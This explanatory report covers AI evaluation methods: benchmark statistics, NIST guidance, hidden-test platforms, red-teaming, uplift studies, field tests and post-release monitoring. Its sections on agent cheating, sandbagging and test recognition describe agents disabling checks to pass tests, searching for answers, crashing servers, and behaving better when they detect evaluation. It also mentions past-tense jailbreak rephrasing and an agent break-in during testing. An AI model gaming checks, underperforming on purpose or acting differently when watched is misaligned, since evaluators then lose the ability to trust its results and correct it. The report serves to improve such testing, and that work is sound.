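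*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks and found that some, including safety benchmarks, do not adequately measure the concepts they are meant to. The researchers worried that opponents of safety testing might use this result, and wrote that they wanted to improve testing. Flaws in a test are a good reason to build a better one and to give the existing scores less weight until then.

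A measurement is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. This is harder to achieve with language models than with most instruments because the models produce text by sampling from probabilities. The same dangerous request can get a refusal one day and detailed instructions the next. Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that such techniques come with no guarantee of correctness or safety by default. When a red team deliberately tries to make a system fail, the outcome also varies with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

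A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that marks an answer as safe whenever it contains the words "I can't help with that" will always give the same answer the same mark. But it will also mark an answer as safe if it contains those words and then explains how to make a poison.

Inconsistent results can also come from the system being tested. One agent might succeed nine times in ten on every task, while another always completes the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth. Their average scores are the same, but users can learn not to give the second agent the task it fails. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), researchers sent NIST their findings on the reliability of agents because they thought them relevant to its draft advice on benchmarks.

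### Sampling error

Testers can ask only some of the possible questions. Sampling error is the part of a result that comes from which questions they happened to ask.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80%. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of that figure is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions:

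√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 points, on either side of the measured 80%, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A second model that scored 84% on a different set of 200 questions might be no better.

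Questions in real benchmarks often come in groups. Five of them may concern the same document or the same piece of software, and a model that has misread the document will probably get several wrong. Suppose the 200 questions form 40 groups of five, and the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.3. The variance then has to be multiplied by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

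1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The margin is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, about 1.48, and becomes 8.2 points, so the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The 200 questions contain as much information as 91 independent ones, and an evaluator who ignored the grouping would report a margin about a third too small. If the correlation were 1, each group would contain only as much information as a single question, and the margin would be over 12 points.

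Testers can reduce sampling error by asking more questions, though they need four times as many to halve it. Adding questions does not fix a badly chosen task. A million capture-the-flag puzzles would measure skill at those puzzles very precisely, even if the testers meant to measure a different skill.

Generalisation is the wider problem of whether a result holds for cases outside the test. Safeguards sometimes fail when someone writes to a model in a language that is rare in its training data, so a refusal rate measured in English may not hold for other languages. The confidence interval around the English rate does not account for this, because it reflects only the uncertainty from sampling the test questions from a larger pool of English questions.

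### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, and its Information Technology Laboratory published a report on this step, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should state which statistical model they are using. A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the results arose, such as whether the questions are a sample from a larger set and how much chance affects each answer.

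Evaluators usually report a single figure, the share of answers that were correct. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says they may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or report the wrong margin of error. In the calculation above, the same 160 correct answers gave a margin of 5.5 or 8.2 points, depending on what the evaluator assumed about the groups.

Keller and colleagues separate two quantities that the single figure does not distinguish. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions that could have been included. The best estimate of each may be the same 80%, but the uncertainty differs.

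Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 independent questions, and always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because running the test again would give the same result. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points, because another 200 questions might have contained more of the kind it fails. Repeating the original questions would not reduce that margin.

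The erratic model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, whichever question it is. Ten runs then amount to 2,000 independent tries, and the margin for both kinds of accuracy falls to about 1.8 points. Real models lie somewhere in between. In symbols, with n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

- for benchmark accuracy: W / (n × m)
- for generalised accuracy: B / n + W / (n × m)

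where W is the average inconsistency within a question and B is the variation between questions. More runs shrink W's contribution, but only more questions can shrink B's.

NIST tried its methods on 22 leading language models and three well-known benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a case, there is good evidence that model A did better on this test, but not that it is better at this kind of question, which is what officials usually want to know.

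The report also recommends a technique that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form it treats each answer as a weighted coin toss. The weighting depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the question difficulties follow a common distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero. A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, but only about 35% on one that is two units harder. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of answers. In NIST's data, this method gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, with narrower margins of error.

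It also showed that chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so either different questions are hard for people and models or the labels were wrong. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about small tables of data and a set about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. An average hides this difference, which is the same as the one between the steady and the erratic model.

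The narrower margins depend on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can test against the data. If the assumptions are wrong, the margins are misleadingly narrow. The "wider class of similar questions" is a harder problem, because although statisticians can define it, it is usually imaginary. Benchmark designers rarely draw their questions at random from any list, and Bean and colleagues found that many use whatever is convenient. Generalised accuracy extends a result to questions like those in the test, but not to what people will ask a model after release. AI 800-3 helps evaluators report uncertainty more honestly, but it doesn't help them judge whether they chose the right test.

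### Why rare harms are hard to exclude

Safety often depends on events that testers never see. If testers send a model 300 independent dangerous requests and it refuses them all, the standard error formula gives a margin of error of zero. That is wrong, because 300 refusals don't prove that the model will refuse the next request.

A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00994, or just under 1%. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses of the same kind. The test can't show whether the true rate is far lower, or even zero.

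A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n clean trials. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million independent clean trials. Three hundred rewordings of the same request would not count as 300 independent trials, for the same reason that grouped questions don't.

An average failure rate understates the risk from attackers because they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers will also choose the requests most likely to work.

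Older industries with serious hazards often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Counting failures in tests will not provide such assurances for very rare harms, so testers have to combine it with deliberate searches for failures and safeguards outside the model.

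### Test questions seen in training

All these calculations assume that the model is seeing the questions for the first time. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are freely available. A model that has trained on the answers may recall them, a problem researchers call data contamination. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose it.

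Contamination can bias a safety test in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge looks more dangerous than it is. But a model that has trained on the requests in a refusal test may refuse those and comply with new ones, in which case it looks safer than it is.

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform for this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outsiders can take part as data providers, who supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, or as model providers, who submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST then runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment, with the same metrics for everyone, and publishes the scores.

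The first three tests all involve images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, they contain between 641 and 10,000 trials each:

- Quantum dots: the model looks at a diagram of electrical measurements and judges what state a tiny semiconductor device is in.
- Genomics: it decides whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants.
- Public safety: it looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show evidence of an emergency.

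By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered a single unnamed example model, with a 95% interval for every score. On the genomics test, the model's average error rate was 0.56, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.57. This rate is the plain average of the false-alarm and miss rates, so tossing a coin would score 0.5. The 10,000 trials let the testers rule out bad luck as the reason the model did worse than chance. For public safety, NIST uses a weighted combination of the two error rates, so the score depends on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is.

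AITE deals well with contamination at first, because a developer cannot train on data it has never had. This protection can weaken if a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, since doing so gradually tunes the model to the hidden questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions or wrong answers.

Keeping test data hidden does not make a test valid if it measures the wrong thing. The first AITE tests measure whether models are useful to scientists and emergency services, and give officials little information about weapons or cyberattacks. NIST's *FAQs* warn that users should not expect similar results on new data and tasks, though results may generalise somewhat once there are many more tests. The road map by NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but the timing depends on capacity and on who takes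 part. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to do badly can decline to take part.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

Secret questions don't help if an agent can find the answers during the test or fool the marking program. The US centre searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* in late 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

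Some agents found information that gave away the solution, which Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination. Others passed the automatic grading without doing the intended task, which they call grader gaming. The centre found both in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into a server through a specified, publicly catalogued flaw.

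| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

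The figures for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are lower bounds, but they are too small to change the overall results. The CVE-Bench figure is nearly as large as the sampling margin on a test of 200 questions. Unlike that margin, it doesn't shrink as testers add questions, and it favours models that cheat over models that follow the instructions. The CVE-Bench logs are still useful, because an agent that crashes a server has shown that it can do some damage, though not that it can exploit the flaw in question.

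NIST also recounts cheating that other evaluators had found. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This suggests the problem will grow as models improve, unless evaluators improve their tests too.

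The measurement is invalid because the evaluator measured something other than what they intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was cheating. Whether a model tends to ignore the spirit of its instructions is a separate but important safety question.

NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre changed its methods. Its staff use several language models to read the logs, because people cannot read them all and spot checks miss rare events. They began with reviewer models that flagged too much, checked the flags by hand and refined the instructions. The models became more reliable when the staff gave them the intended solution to compare with what the agent had done.

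The centre also decided to run its coding tests entirely offline. But in cyber tests it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because human security researchers need these too. Its old CVE-Bench instructions forbade agents to look up more details about the flaw, and the new ones expressly allow them to download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher might.

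Strict rules can distort a measurement as badly as loose ones, because an agent barred from legitimate methods will look less capable than it is. Evaluators also need to agree on the rules if their scores are to be compared. The centre's staff realised from other evaluators' published logs that they had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the others had not.

### Weak elicitation

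Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A model's score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and the examples in the test, and also on the tools and computing power the model can use while answering. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains in mathematics and science when developers let the same model generate more intermediate steps before it answers. A score of 20% therefore describes the model's performance with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget.

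Evidence that a model can do something is stronger than evidence that it cannot. If a model writes a working attack, testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, they may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

Refusals also make test results harder to interpret. A model that refuses a request may still know the answer, and researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Testers who count refusals as failures are partly measuring the safeguards, which an attacker may be able to get around. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

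Testers can reduce the problem by trying several prompts and larger budgets. If doubling the budget still raises the score, they haven't found the limit. How hard they should try depends on the decision the test will inform. Someone worried about weapons needs to know the most that a skilled and patient user could get out of the model. A hospital needs to know how the model performs when a tired doctor types a hurried question, and would be misled by a score that took experts weeks to obtain.

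For the most dangerous subjects, a realistic test might require the model to help with part of a weapon. Testers then use safer substitutes and have to argue that success on the substitute implies success on the real task, which is again a problem of construct validity.

### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and observe whether it behaves well. These tests work best if the model treats the situation as real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test can appear less capable or more cooperative than it is.

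Good behaviour in a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have behaved worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51%, so it provides almost no evidence of safety.

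More trials of the same kind don't help much. The 300 clean trials described earlier would put an upper bound on the failure rate only in situations that the model takes for tests. Bad results are usually more informative, because a model that misbehaves when it may suspect a test has at least shown that it can misbehave. They still need careful interpretation, since a model might do something in what it takes for a game that it would not do otherwise.

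### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release don't reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. Weak tests explain part of the gap. For instance, some multiple-choice benchmarks let a model find the right option by a shortcut. But even a well-made test can miss a harm that depends on real users.

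They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

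Tests in tidy conditions often overstate how useful a system will be at work. One agent, for example, wrote code that functioned but needed considerable human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. The same tests can also understate danger, because testers cannot foresee every use or every attack. Simply marking all scores down would therefore be the wrong way to correct for the gap between tests and real use.

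The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and models have become much more capable since. But its main reasons for doubt concern the tests and still apply. A more capable model is likely to be better at finding loopholes and at noticing that it is being tested.

Evaluators can measure the gap by tracking systems after release and comparing predicted failures with actual ones. In March 2026, NIST staff argued for such monitoring as a complement to testing before release. Monitoring would supply the evidence of predictive validity that most benchmarks lack, but it requires records of how people use the systems, and the companies that run the systems hold most of these records.

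## The kinds of test that governments recommend

Monitoring is one of several methods that can make up for the limits of a test score. NAIAC argued in its third finding of May 2024 that methods "will need to be robust and diverse". It accepted that technical checks find vulnerabilities but thought they were probably not enough on their own. It wanted qualitative assessments as well as scores, and social scientists to work with engineers.

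In February 2024, the British AI Safety Institute had listed its methods as automated capability tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and evaluations of AI agents. NAIAC's list had more about social factors. It included controlled settings in which people interact with AI, tests for bias, attention to how organisations handle safety, pilots, staged releases and impact studies before and after release.

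### What the 86% figure counted

To support its finding, NAIAC reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) looked at what the system could do, while few looked at how people interact with it or how it affects society. The committee cited *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) and testimony from its co-author William Isaac of DeepMind.

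Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers. Suppose the danger is that a model gives out harmful biological information. At the capability layer, a tester checks whether the model will produce that information. At the human interaction layer, a researcher might study how hard it is for people to use the information for harm, or whether someone using the model as a laboratory assistant could make a dangerous compound by accident. At the systemic layer, analysts might model how a new biological hazard would spread.

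For their count, the co-authors and reviewers gathered every evaluation of social and ethical risk that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included a paper or online report only if somebody had applied its method to a generative system. They then coded each evaluation by type of output, area of harm and layer. Most were in the capability layer, and the researchers described evaluations in the other two layers as rare, which agrees with NAIAC's figure.

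But NAIAC's phrase "all evaluations" of generative AI is too broad, because the review covered only safety evaluations. Including ordinary tests of mathematics and coding would probably have given capability an even larger share. The review also counted a quick benchmark and a long study with users as one evaluation each, so the 86% is not a share of money or effort. The figure includes red-teaming as well as benchmarks, because the researchers classed red-teaming as a capability method.

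Many evaluations within a layer were also similar. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent different groups of people, 60 of which covered only text. Across all kinds of harm, they found four evaluations of audio output and none of video.

The figure is dated, because it describes the field just before the first government institutes opened. Later researchers have described a similar imbalance without repeating the count. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), few tests used conversations of several turns, and most of these assumed a hostile user. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps how developers and outside evaluators cover social impacts rather than how many evaluations belong to each layer, so it doesn't update the 86%.

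### Automated capability tests

Automated capability tests, which include most benchmarks, are the easiest kind to repeat, because software gives the tasks to the model and marks the results. For an agent, the task may be a long job on a simulated computer network. These tests show whether a model can do a task under stated conditions, and whether it does better than an earlier model.

Most of the cost of a benchmark comes at the start, when experts write the tasks and check the answers. An agency can then run it on each new model for little more than the price of the computing. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark made in partnership with the US testing centre. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

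Testers can save more money by using one AI model to write the questions or mark another model's answers. Weidinger and colleagues warn that models from the same family may share blind spots, and that a company may update the marking model between tests. They also think this method is better at catching harmful output than at catching what a system leaves out or where it performs badly for some users.

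A benchmark can also consistently measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe a stereotype test based on pairs of associated words. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a bad score without expressing a harmful stereotype.

Even a sound test of a model's chemistry knowledge can't show whether a novice would understand the answers, notice a mistake in them or have found the same information in a textbook. In January 2026 the US testing centre published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks. According to NIST, it also covers when these tests are more or less useful than other kinds.

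### Red-teaming

A red team looks for failures that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Its members get access to a system and a fixed amount of time to reach a goal, such as making the system explain how to produce a nerve agent. They try different approaches, build on whatever nearly works and record their successes. This shows whether a determined person can make the system fail, and how.

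The term "red-teaming" covers very different exercises, and the cost depends mostly on who takes part. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, about 2,200 visitors attacked chatbots in 50-minute sessions. Testing a model's safeguards against biological weapons may take a few specialists several weeks, and some of them may need security clearance.

NAIAC reported in 2024 that practitioners had no consensus on best practice for red-teaming and no standards for documenting or disclosing results. It cited *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a January 2024 paper by Hoda Heidari and colleagues, who compared exercises in the AI industry with the research literature. The exercises differed in what was tested, who the testers were, what resources they had and what happened to the results, and their purpose was often vague. The researchers offered a bank of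 questions to guide future exercises.

The lack of agreed practice makes results hard to compare. If one company reports 40 successful attacks on its chatbot and another reports 10, the first company's chatbot may be easier to attack, or its red team may be better.

Since then, NIST has made some progress on vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them, with a focus on agents (NIST, 2026). The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is open for comment until 18 December. With common terms, two red teams can at least establish that they tried the same kind of attack. But a classification doesn't settle how long a team should work or what it should publish, so much of Heidari and colleagues' criticism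 still applies.

Testing an agent can also be dangerous, as the July 2026 break-in by agents under test showed. That autumn, the US testing centre published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to a NIST notice. An organisation that red-teams a capable agent now has to budget for isolating it and for responding if it escapes.

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not that ordinary users will often run into it. Red teams are also likely to miss harms that are spread over many conversations. If a chatbot gives women slightly worse career advice, for example, each reply may look acceptable on its own.

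### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much AI changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. The treatment group can use the AI system, while the control group usually has only basic internet access. Ideally, the people who mark the results don't know who was in which group. The difference between the groups' results is the estimated uplift.

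Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the treatment group is unlikely to do better just because it has more chemists. Giving the control group internet access brings the estimate closer to the model's marginal risk.

On 24 November 2026, NIST published an initial draft of guidance on these studies, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). NIST will take comments until 22 February 2027, and the final version could be quite different.

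Small uplift studies can easily mislead. Suppose 200 people try a difficult planning task, half of them with AI. Thirty of the 100 people with AI succeed, and 20 of the 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. The result is consistent with AI making no difference, but also with AI more than doubling the success rate, from 20% to 42%. A company could accurately report "no statistically significant uplift", but that wouldn't show that the model was safe.

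If the true success rates were 30% and 20%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 38% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. With the same success rates, their interval would then run from about 3 to 17 points.

The problem is worse when success is rare. If AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%, it would triple the number of people who can do something dangerous, but the researchers would need about 765 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase.

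Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues met this difficulty in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. On one step, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Too few people finished the whole sequence for the main comparison to show much, but enough succeeded at growing cells to give a hint of an effect. The trial ended in August 2025, and the models it used are far behind those of late 2026.

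### Problems with the control group

People who don't use AI are getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Participants in the control group may also use a commercial chatbot after hours, or get tips from someone in the treatment group.

This makes the AI look less helpful than it is. In the example above, suppose 30 of the 100 people in the control group secretly use the AI and benefit fully from it. The group's expected success rate rises from 20% to 23%, and the apparent uplift shrinks from 10 points to 7. To keep an 80% chance of detecting this smaller difference, the researchers would need about 620 people in each group, more than twice as many as before.

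When tasks are short, researchers can learn more from a small group by randomising the tasks instead of the people. In early 2025, the research organisation METR studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks, and allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had sped them up. Today's coding agents are much better, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on participants' own impressions of how much AI helped. The design suits weapons studies less well, because someone who learns a laboratory technique with AI can't forget it before the next task.

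According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proper incentives may also have a dramatic effect on how well participants do. A student working for a flat fee may give up after an hour on a problem that a committed attacker would work on for months.

### Should uplift studies aim for a yes or no?

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and concluded that neither statistical power nor formal hypothesis tests made sense for these studies. It recommends a detailed description, with both numbers and observations, of how AI changes what people do in the laboratory. This is partly because regulators and designers don't currently use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions, so nobody needs a single unambiguous answer.

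This is a good argument if the purpose is to improve a safeguard. Seeing that novices rely on the model to work out why an experiment failed teaches an engineer more than an average score does. But companies and governments already base release decisions partly on safety evaluations, and some of these decisions are close to yes or no. An official making such a decision needs to know roughly how large the uplift is, which is hard to estimate without a control group.

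Researchers can both assign people at random and watch closely what they do. If money limits the sample, they should publish the whole confidence interval. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally recommends that reports make clear what an experiment did and didn't have the power to show.

Practitioners are starting to share methods for randomised controlled trials, which include uplift studies. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for the research organisation RAND. The solutions they documented include standard libraries of tasks, so that teams don't each have to invent their own, and evaluation infrastructure with version control. Versions matter because, if a developer updates a model during a trial, the first and last participants will have used different products. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI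 Evaluation* (2026) draws on medicine, where researchers already have reporting rules for trials that involve AI.

Uplift studies are the most expensive kind of pre-release test. Researchers have to recruit and supervise participants, and sometimes equip a laboratory. By the time they publish, the developer may have replaced the model. The studies also measure only how much a model helps a person, so they could miss the main danger if an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided.

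### Field tests

In a field test, people use an AI system for its intended purpose, in its normal setting or a similar one, while testers record what happens. The results can show whether the system works there and whom it harms.

NIST launched a programme of this kind, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in May 2024, the same month as NAIAC's paper. ARIA tests an application at three levels. Model testing checks whether the application does what its makers claim. In red-teaming, testers try to break its safeguards, and in field testing, ordinary users try it out. The pilot used low-stakes scenarios, including a meal planner and a chatbot that discusses television series without giving away the plot.

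The meal planner shows what each level might add. In model testing, it may leave nuts out of every menu for a user with a nut allergy. A red team may get it to include them by insisting that the allergy is gone. An ordinary user might mention the allergy once, chat about a child's birthday party, and then get a recipe for almond cake. This fault appears without any attack, and a test made up of single questions would miss it.

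Because ARIA tests the same application at all three levels, evaluators can check whether laboratory results predict what happens with users. But ARIA's users followed set scenarios, so they may have behaved differently from how they would at home. NIST has not mentioned a new round of the programme in its recent AI announcements.

In September 2024, NAIAC applied the same idea to the police, recommending field tests of the AI tools that law enforcement agencies use. Software that does well in a laboratory can do badly in a police station if the force's cameras are poor, or if officers treat a suggested match as proof. NAIAC had warned in its May paper that people may miss an AI system's mistakes because they trust it too much.

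Later research on face recognition supports this advice. The usual safeguard is for a person to review each match the software suggests. David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado and his co-authors found that people vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). The AI systems performed about as well as the higher-scoring people, so a reviewer who is poor at recognizing faces might miss the systems' mistakes.

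Suppose the software suggests the wrong person in 50 of every 1,000 searches. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong matches lets 5 through, while one who rejects 40% lets 30 through. Six times as many innocent people come under suspicion with the second reviewer, but a laboratory test of the software alone would not detect this difference.

A useful police trial would introduce the tool in some districts before others, ideally chosen at random, and compare them. It would count wrongful stops as well as arrests, and record who was stopped. This takes months and needs legal oversight, because errors can harm people. The results may not transfer to another city, and officers may be more careful than usual while researchers are watching. Some systems are also too dangerous to test in the field, such as a model that might help members of the public build weapons.

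### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means measuring a system once it is at least partly in operation. It is useful because rare failures may appear only after millions of people have used a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), describes the state of the practice. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that the US testing centre held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

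Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service is consistent across the computers that run it
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether the output is good and transparent
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and rules
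- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which would fit the earlier finding that few evaluations examine human interaction.

Practitioners lacked basic guidance. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others didn't know what to do when they found an anomaly, or where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each has its own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

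The information is also scattered. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and the customers usually can't see its training data or inner workings. An employer may not know which AI systems its staff use, because some of them use personal accounts. Companies could share more of their logs, but these may contain private conversations that they can't legally pass on without consent. Removing private details protects users but makes the logs less informative.

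Monitoring large numbers of conversations can also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that an automated monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in every thousand harmless ones. Reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms along with the 90 real cases, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling up human review as a barrier to monitoring, along with cost, competitive pressure and a shortage of qualified staff.

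Monitoring usually finds a harm only after it has begun. It also works badly for models with published weights, because someone who runs a private copy doesn't have to send logs to anyone. Rao and colleagues limited their scope to the AI system and the parts that interact with it directly, leaving out wider economic and social trends. Finding out whether people are losing their jobs because of AI would require other data, such as employment surveys.

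NIST AI 800-4 mainly lists problems for others to solve, but NIST has started on one of them, the handling of incidents. After its May 2026 workshop on the subject, it named updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as an area for future work. It also plans work on collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

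### Which tests can find which harms

| Kind of test | Harms it can detect | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability test | Dangerous knowledge and skills, known types of bias or error | Harms that depend on the user or the setting |
| Red-teaming | Safeguards that a determined attacker can get past, unexpected failures | Common but subtle harms, such as slightly worse advice for one group |
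| Uplift study | Misuse by people who could not do the task without AI | Small or rare effects, harm by agents acting alone |
| Field test | Overreliance, unfair treatment and errors in a particular workplace or service | Rare disasters, harms in other settings |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures, new kinds of misuse, gradual changes in performance | Harm from private copies, anything that nobody logs or reports |

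Checking hiring software for bias, for example, calls for both an automated test with matched applications and a field test of how recruiters use the rankings. For the risk that models help people build weapons, an automated test can screen every new model cheaply, and an uplift study makes sense for models with worrying scores.

Public bodies have taken up the more technical methods first. The American and British institutes both use red-teaming and regularly run automated tests. The British institute has included uplift studies among its methods since 2024, and NIST now has draft guidance on them. NIST has also surveyed the problems of monitoring but has not yet published a standard method for it.

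The social methods on NAIAC's list are still much rarer. ARIA brought human interaction into a federal testing programme, but its pilot used only low-stakes applications. Neither the American nor the British institute focuses on testing for bias. Pilots and impact studies take longer than most release schedules allow, and they need the cooperation of the employer or police force that uses the system. NAIAC's request to consider organisational safety practices seems to have had the least effect.

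## What public institutes have found by testing AI models

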